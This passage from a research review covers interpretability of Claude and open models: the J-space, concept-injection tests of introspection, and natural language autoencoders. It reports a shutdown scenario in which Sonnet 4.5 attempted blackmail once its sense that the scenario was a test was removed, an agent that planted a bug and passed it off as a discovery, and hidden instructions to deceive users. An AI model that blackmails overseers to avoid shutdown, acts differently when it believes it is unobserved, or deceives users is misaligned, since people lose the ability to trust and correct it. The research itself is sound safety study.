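| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | yes (one sentence was French) | yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and the related inferences on essentially every trial, but it barely affected how the model continued the text or whether it detected the foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all tasks. A word in the readout can therefore be correct without affecting what the model is doing.

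In a second experiment, the relevant information was missing from the readout. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping any number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

When the researchers asked for the line length instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the passage and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at still more positions, although the model never had to write one, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages. Questions about verb tense, dialect and tone had a similar effect, because the name of the property entered the J-space mainly when the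 question called for it.

These experiments are small, but they show that fluent continuation doesn't depend on the direction the model uses to name the language. Swapping the direction for the word "Spanish" leaves most of the model's representation of Spanish unchanged, so continuation and naming may still use some of the same knowledge.

If the model used "spider" in the J-space to reach "8", it can draw on the same representation when its explanation mentions a spider, so some stated reasoning may share its contents with silent reasoning. In the line-break case, the model can correctly answer "46" when asked about the line, but the question itself brought that number into the J-space. Users therefore learn little from the answer about what the J-space held while the model was choosing where to break the line.

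In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this with people, who can often describe slow, step-by-step thinking but invent explanations for much of their other behaviour. They cite the mismatch between how Haiku adds and how it says it adds as a likely example of the same split. That fits the evidence from Sonnet's longer sum, although Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59 lie outside the J-space.

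Having the right concepts in the J-space also isn't enough for a faithful explanation. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show the order in which the model used them or how they relate.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out what the whole J-space contributes, Gurnee and colleagues removed its 10 strongest directions at each position, in bands of layers of varying width. They kept the directions for any tokens among the intact model's 10 most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just delete its immediate answer.

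Removing the widest band cut accuracy on questions with an unspoken step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had essentially no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

In its summary of the work, Anthropic says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That wording is too strong, because the results don't quite divide between thinking and routine tasks. Performance fell on TriviaQA, which mostly tests factual recall, but held up on multiple-choice questions. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the prompt contains the answer or a short list of options. The tasks where it fell require the model to produce its own words, and the researchers spared only the most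 likely next tokens, not words the model would need later in its answer. Some of the decline could therefore come from impaired writing.

On school maths problems, the model's performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think this is because the text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This supports the idea that written steps can help produce the answer by partly replacing internal ones.

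Removing the J-space also changed how models described their experience. When asked for a stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its processing, but in a flatter, more mechanical style. Its descriptions of other people's feelings changed in the same way, which suggests that the removal affects how the model writes about experience in general. The change is therefore poor evidence that the model's statements about itself report something it feels.

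### What the model could say but leaves out

A model doesn't always write down the contents it could put into words. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. While it read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

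In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and started its reply for it with the option it usually rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens. In 88% of cases the model still argued for that option, so a reader would see no sign in the text of the conflict in the activations.

Some readouts are harder to interpret. When a model was told not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the readout in 82% of trials after post-training and 30% before it. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to comply. But they found the word only under that instruction and haven't shown that the failure causes it, so it could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

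The strongest evidence that what a model says shares contents with its internal processing comes from a training experiment. Researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained Haiku 4.5 only on thoughtful replies to these questions, never on the tasks themselves, and then tested it without any such question.

In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. The model's dishonesty score, which runs from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the J-space. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

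A second test, which used hidden instructions to deceive users, gave a less clear result. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them from the untrained model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect did not depend on the new training.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens finds directions for single tokens, but many concepts span several tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built a rough extension that uses passages leading up to a word to find one direction for the whole word. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the first tokens of the names. But the extension sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its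 vocabulary in advance.

The lens may also miss reportable contents in the lower layers. To check this without the lens, the researchers fed the network blends of two country names. In the lowest layers, the activation shifted smoothly as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it settled on one country or the other. The J-lens readouts also start to make sense at that layer, so something does change there, but lower layers could still hold contents that the lens can't read.

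A deeper objection is that the method assumes its conclusion, because it selects directions for their effect on words. Anthropic published outside researchers' invited replies to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one reply, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form one connected system. Some directions might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, by separate mechanisms. The lens also selects directions that can have large effects, so their wide influence may partly reflect the selection.

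Gurnee and colleagues have a partial reply. They identified the 1% of attention heads that carry J-space contents most strongly and accurately from one position to another. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not lower it. Switching off the J-space heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. So at least one mechanism serves many J-space contents, though Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive because it rests on averages and the heads might carry only parts of the J-space.

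### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, reasoning and control of action. "Available" here describes how a system handles information. Neither the paper nor the comparison with the brain establishes whether a model feels anything.

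Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the human workspace. In the human workspace, loops between brain areas keep information active, whereas a standard language model passes information up through its layers once for each token. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, because its directions use the same units that carry everything else.

Their suggestions led to further tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to either name that country or name a different one. Removing "France" from the lower part of the J-space barely affected performance on the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake on the second. In another test, which is still preliminary, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that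 began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

### Testing the claims on open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights. Anthropic has released the code, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports in his commentary that he and others replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

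Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results overwhelming, and he had expected something like it. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it recalls facts such as "basketball" that it may or may not need later. Many later computations might use that fact, so it makes sense for the network to store it in one consistent direction. The model sometimes has to write "basketball", so that direction is likely to correspond to the word. On this view, the J-lens works because words are a convenient approximation to the model's concepts, and it will miss some concepts and produce false positives.

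He also considers a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital, without identifying France as a separate step. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate fact worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps were about equally effective. The rhymes and multi-step sums are harder to explain this way, and he finds them more persuasive. He is less confident that the finer details, such as how the J-space connects to the rest of the network, will hold for other models.

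## When a model's report about itself counts as evidence

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that it had a spider in mind, researchers at Anthropic can check the statement against its J-space. Almost everyone else has only the statement and needs to know how much it is worth. A report is evidence of a state if the model gives it more often when the state is present than when it is absent. Bayes' rule puts this as

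odds after the report = odds before it × *P*(report | state) / *P*(report | no state)

Suppose a model writes "I'm unsure" with 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The remark's likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so it triples the odds that an answer is wrong. If the model wrote it equally often with both, the ratio would be 1 and the remark would not change the odds.

### What the report has to depend on

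A high ratio doesn't show how the information reached the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four conditions that a report such as "I'm thinking about spiders" must meet to count as introspective.

To count as evidence, a model's report about itself has to be accurate, meaning that the model's activations contain something that fits the description. The report also has to depend on those activations, which Lindsey calls grounding. If researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model should write "ants". A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it probably learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever its activations contained.

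Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that an intervention that changes a model's internal state may also change its report by a separate route, so a matching report doesn't prove that the state caused it. For example, training a model on risky bets might make it take risks and also make it more likely to write the word "risk" about anything. Its statement "I like taking risks" would be true, but the preference wouldn't have caused it.

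The report's dependence on the internal state also must not pass through text that anyone could read. A model that has written three paragraphs about spiders can infer from them that it is representing spiders, but so can the user. Lindsey's condition excludes inferences from the model's own output. Privileged access, a wider idea, means knowledge of a system's states that an outside observer with the same text could not have, so it also excludes inferences from the prompt.

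Lastly, the report has to rest on a representation of the state as the model's own. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the pattern for "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the pattern then makes it write "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and private, even though the model hadn't registered the state before writing the word. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought makes it less likely that the pattern produced the answer in this way, because stimulating "love" wouldn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the last condition.

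People often fail such tests too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment where shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what had influenced people in experiments like this. The outsiders did about as well as the people themselves, which suggests that both were relying on common beliefs about why people do things. The equivalent control for a language model is a second model that sees the same text and guesses what influenced the first.

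### Lighter and stricter definitions

Researchers disagree about how many of these conditions a self-report must meet to count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a lightweight definition, which requires only that the self-report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. One of their cases is a model that estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax.

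In the earlier example with four candidate tokens, the top token has a probability of 63.7% at a temperature of 1. This rises to 86.9% at 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at 2, so high temperatures produce stranger text. If a model produces a rambling paragraph and then reports that its temperature is probably high, it may be right, and the temperature did help cause the report. But the program applies the temperature after the network has computed the scores, so the model can only infer the setting from the text unless someone provides it.

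Song, Lederman and colleagues use the temperature case in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* to argue for a stricter definition. They say a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models could appear to meet the lightweight definition while failing this one. The limit on computation matters because anyone with the weights and the text can recompute every activation, so without the limit no model could ever have privileged access.

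Some philosophers think that no definition of this kind is strict enough. They argue that a language model has no lasting subject whose states it could know. They also point out that a person in pain can't be mistaken about whose pain it is, whereas a model that infers a state from text could draw the same conclusion about another system. And if self-monitoring were enough for introspection, every complex system would introspect, since they all regulate themselves somehow. These objections matter more for deciding what to call the ability than for deciding whether to rely on a report, since drivers are right to trust a fuel gauge even though it has no self.

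### Predicting oneself

The most direct behavioural test of privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were still more accurate.

That is good evidence that the model has privileged access, but not that it represents its own states. The model could simply simulate its own answer, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and Binder's group also noted. If someone asks whether its reply to a question would begin with a vowel, it can start computing the reply and check the first letter without any information about how it computes replies.

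The advantage also isn't consistent. Karvonen and colleagues found none when they compared two small models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found only a slight one. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models' answers to questions about language revealed what those particular models had learned. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) attributes any advantage a model had in describing itself largely to similarity between models. A model's statement that a sentence is grammatical may therefore be as much evidence about a closely related model as about itself.

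In another kind of test, models predict numbers that researchers compute from their activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her", then measured how far each description's activation lay along a chosen direction and sorted the results into two groups. After seeing labelled examples in its prompt, the model often predicted a new sentence's group correctly.

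Singh and colleagues showed that this doesn't require access to activations. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors from the network's lookup table, before any layer had processed the sentence, and it matched or beat the model. When they chose directions by training a probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer reflected a meaningful difference between sentences, the model did barely better than it would have by always naming the larger group. This second result is weaker evidence against introspection than it seems, because people can report being hungry even though they can't report the average firing rate of a random set of their neurons.

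They reached a similar conclusion about a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is told that it is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three levels described the internal strength of its original belief. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", and not the conflicting statement, was right 57% of the time. The model could therefore have succeeded without examining its internal state. The comparison doesn't show that Gemma used the classifier's method, because the classifier could learn from several hundred examples and Gemma was given only 30.

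### Injecting a thought

In tests on ordinary behaviour, researchers also rarely know the state a report is about. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (March 2026) dealt with this by holding the model's functional state fixed and changing only the framing, and the reports still shifted. Researchers can go further with concept injection, which puts a known state into the model.

Lindsey, who also led the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, told several Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their neural networks. He then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial with the word "dust" worked like this:

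1. He extracted the activation pattern for "dust" from the prompt "Tell me about dust", as Gurnee and colleagues did for their concepts.
2. He added this pattern at one layer and a chosen strength, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reply. It counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right one, and made the claim before mentioning the word.

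Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio for a successful report is at least about 7. But a denial is very weak evidence. Even if all the other replies had been denials, the likelihood ratio for a denial would be 0.8, which would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

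Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. Injecting the same concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought just so it could mention the injected concept, so Lindsey tried a version in which it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had an effect only when they were about four times as strong as the concept vectors, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

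In some failures, the model denied detecting an injected thought but still used the injected word. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported the thought, so the correction could have come from reading its own output.

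The result also depends on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, a ratio of about 2. Only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at awareness of the injected concept. This question is closer to what a user would ask, and a "yes" to it is much weaker evidence.

Another experiment tested reports about intention. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected a representation of "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the report depended on the earlier activations. The second report was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A report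 can therefore meet the conditions for grounding and privacy and still mislead readers if the state it depends on isn't the one it describes.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Several groups have tried concept injection on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent replies at any layer. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

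If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses were also mostly common, concrete and pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald suspect that the right guesses come from steering, since adding a concept to a model's activations makes the model talk about it. They tested this in several ways:

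- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it claimed to detect a thought about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers.
- When they made the model say the concept before the trial began ("Bread." instead of "Ok."), naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. Right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the injection needed time to overcome "apple".

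Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something has happened without knowing what, and make up the rest, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, uses the phrase "partial introspection". If Lederman and Mahowald are right, "I detect a thought" and "it's about bread" need to be assessed separately, even in the same sentence, because the model could name the concept correctly just because the injected concept leaked into its output.

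The detection is also less certain than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, the injected model claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection in itself more often than either of these, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't fully explain the result. But trials without an injection can't reveal that tendency, because it appears only after an injection.

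*Introspection or entropy?* raises this objection about open models in general, arguing that a "yes" may result from the intervention distorting the output. Control questions can test for this only if they are hard enough. Injections rarely change the answer to "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", because the model is so sure of it.

### How the wording changes the answer

A model may also have information about an injection that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a cleaner design than Lindsey's. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then asked the model about it. They had written that part in advance, so its text contained no trace of the concept, and the injection could affect the answer only through the stored keys and values.

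With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The group then changed only the prompt, adding a text that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, which raised the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 50.

The logit lens showed a strong signal even where the output didn't. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and the last two or three layers then suppressed it. The group also asked the model which of nine concepts had been injected and read the answer at layer 62. Under the best prompt, this reading carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9), about as much as narrowing nine candidates down to three. It was almost always right for "programming"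 and never right for "cats" or "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald reply that this does not refute the view that detection is content-agnostic, because an injection can leave traces without the model recognising them as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They found that prompts that improved detection in Qwen-32B also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68), but found no significant relationship in the two larger models they tested.

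The effects of wording are hard to reconcile with a simple picture of a model examining itself. The measure here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injections the model reports and the share of normal trials in which it reports none:

| Description of the intervention | Added text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the activations (true) | none | 50% |
| Concepts in the activations (true) | explanation of introspection | 70% |
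| Changed weights (false) | explanation of introspection | 84% |
| Something that makes a concept "salient" | none | 68% |
| Something that makes a concept "salient" | meaningless filler | 84% |

In the third row, the model's "yes" distinguished injections from normal trials well, but it was agreeing that someone had retrained its weights, which was false. A researcher could use the answer to detect an injection but shouldn't trust it as a description of what happened. The explanation of introspection had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a prompt that makes one model's reports informative can make another's less accurate.

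Injections also shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on ordinary questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on a question about injections was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the probability shifted more on these ordinary questions than on the questions about injections.

### An injected thought or just an odd situation

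In Lindsey's design, the model's state is also unusual whenever an activation is altered. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had. But they also frequently reported an injection when the prompt had supplied the obsession. Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that a thought had been injected, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three.

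These models evidently can't tell where an unusual state came from. They may still monitor their states, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because a system could register what a state contains without knowing its origin. People often notice that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing why. Conversely, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values exceeded some threshold would reliably detect strong injections, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can't establish Lindsey's last condition, and that researchers will need evidence of how the network produces the report.

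Shiller (2026) reaches a similarly sceptical view in *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December 2026. He repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that factors other than introspection can account for much of the apparent success. He adds that the most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that outsiders can't examine, and argues that companies now have to show that their models differ from open ones.

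That seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof. Opus 4.1 passed controls that some open models fail, including the unrelated questions. But Lindsey didn't include a condition like the one in which the prompt supplied the obsession, and nobody outside Anthropic can add it.

### When the model doesn't know what changed

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters on a broader range of changes. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, he altered its residual stream, an attention head or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from unaltered runs.

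In the largest set of trials, the models' answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Because many null results come from experiments too small to detect an effect, Ferrara calculated how large the effect could be and found it was below 0.15 percentage points.

In two of the models, a linear probe detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report the alterations, and it was right in all 200 test trials, half of which used alterations it hadn't seen in training. So the activations of the models without this training contained usable information about the alterations that was missing from their answers, much as Qwen 2.5 7B's activations contained information about medical hazards that its replies left out.

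The result is narrower than the 78,000 measurements suggest. The trials behind the 0.5007 came from just two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the other six answered far fewer questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would also have found a null result for Qwen-32B with their plain question if they had counted only its answers. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, whatever is happening in its activations.

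In Ferrara's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that he could score, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. That confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. This is a weak signal, but it shows that a model's stated confidence can be informative even when its yes-or-no answers aren't. Researchers who rely only on those answers may miss it.

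### Tracing the report to its cause

In a study from October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues looked for the kind of evidence that Singh's group asks for. They tested whether a model uses the same parts of its network to make a decision and to describe how it decides.

They first gave models preferences that nobody could guess. For example, Gregor Samsa might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Random weights from −100 to 100 determined his choices:

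*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction places each attribute between 0 and 1. Suppose noise has a weight of −100, capacity has a weight of 50, and two machines match on every other attribute. The first, with noise at 0.2 and capacity at 0.6, scores −20 + 30 = 10. The second, with noise at 0.6 and capacity at 0.9, scores −60 + 45 = −15, so Samsa picks the first.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 such characters without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, then compared its answers with the weights that best explained its actual choices. The model couldn't look back at its choices, and it couldn't use common sense to guess the weights because they were random.

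Early in training, at step 1,000, the model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights behind its choices and the intended ones. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones behind its choices. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences fairly accurately from practice in making decisions, with no training in describing them.

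To find out what had changed, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character, and both models chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to its choices and to its descriptions. The cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. Descriptions relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

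This suggests that a model can describe a preference if it stores the preference early enough in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In a further intervention, the researchers kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect, which supports this explanation.

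The method can't yet certify that an individual model's reports are accurate, because scores varied widely within each group and the groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues say that a high score is good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score isn't strong evidence that it's inaccurate. An accurate model with a low score might have reached the right description by another route. The preferences tested were also far simpler than most of the reasons people ask a chatbot about.

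Still, the test addresses grounding directly, and it doesn't require researchers to understand the report. It also shows that self-reports can be accurate about something as specific as five random numbers, which is hard to explain as imitation of how people talk. The smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, made good choices, but their descriptions correlated negatively with those choices.

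### Why an assistant's yes and no are both weak

Post-training affects both what a model says about itself and what it can report. In Lindsey's experiments, models without post-training often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and none of these models reported a thought more often when one was present than when it was absent. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms, while some older public versions were reluctant to take part.

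A model's tendency to refuse can hide information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed the directions linked to refusal from Gemma 3 27B. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. If all the other replies were denials, the likelihood ratio for "no" fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A denial was therefore almost uninformative before the change and moderately informative after it.

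The same habit could explain why vague questions worked better in Qwen-32B. Asking about altered activations may trigger a learned denial that asking what seems "salient" does not. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider two other explanations for the suppressed signal. Models may have been trained on few texts in which an AI detects such changes, or they may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The researchers haven't tested any of the three explanations.

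A model may also claim an inner state it doesn't have, because its training data includes many human descriptions of inner life and the prompt in an injection experiment describes what to look for. When Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept "algorithms", it compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. The experiment can check whether the model detected a concept and named it correctly, but it provides no evidence for the rest of the description.

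The small OLMo 2 model that Šekrst tested usually denied being conscious, but usually claimed to be conscious when she told it to ignore its guidelines. Changing the instructions probably didn't change whether the model was conscious, so neither answer is strong evidence. Training is also most likely to have supplied a ready answer to questions of this kind. Reports are better evidence when training text could not have supplied the answer, as with how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to a noisy washing machine, and when researchers can compare the reports with what the model does.

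## Systems trained to describe activations in words

Ordinary training never compares a model's statements about itself with its activations. Several research groups have built systems that write plain English and are trained on activations, or at least on known facts about how a model works. Their output reads much like an assistant's account of itself. What the training rewards determines whether that output is a measurement of the network or just another report.

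### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published the best-known of these systems in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which an English text replaces the list of features. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, called the target. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training works like this:

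1. Researchers run the target on a text and record the activation *h* at one position, in a layer about two thirds of the way up.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, and insert *h* where the list of numbers for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads *z*, but not the original text, and produces an estimate *ĥ*(*z*) of the activation.
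4. An update moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to *h*. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

Both copies therefore work to reduce the same quantity:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

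FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

If the loss is 0.08 and guessing the average would give 0.32, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.75. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require readable English, and verbalizers that started as plain copies of the target wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. The way the descriptions talk about a model's thoughts therefore comes partly from another model's guesses.

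In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a verse about a rabbit. The description also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which do not appear in the prompt.

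To test whether the activation contained a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, but some completions were garbled.

### What the descriptions contain

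Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on one test. A language model that read the original text would do well on all five, so the tests show that the descriptions preserve information from the activations, but not that they add anything to what the text already provides.

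In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. So the activations contained information missing from its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the same questions would reveal little about a stronger model.

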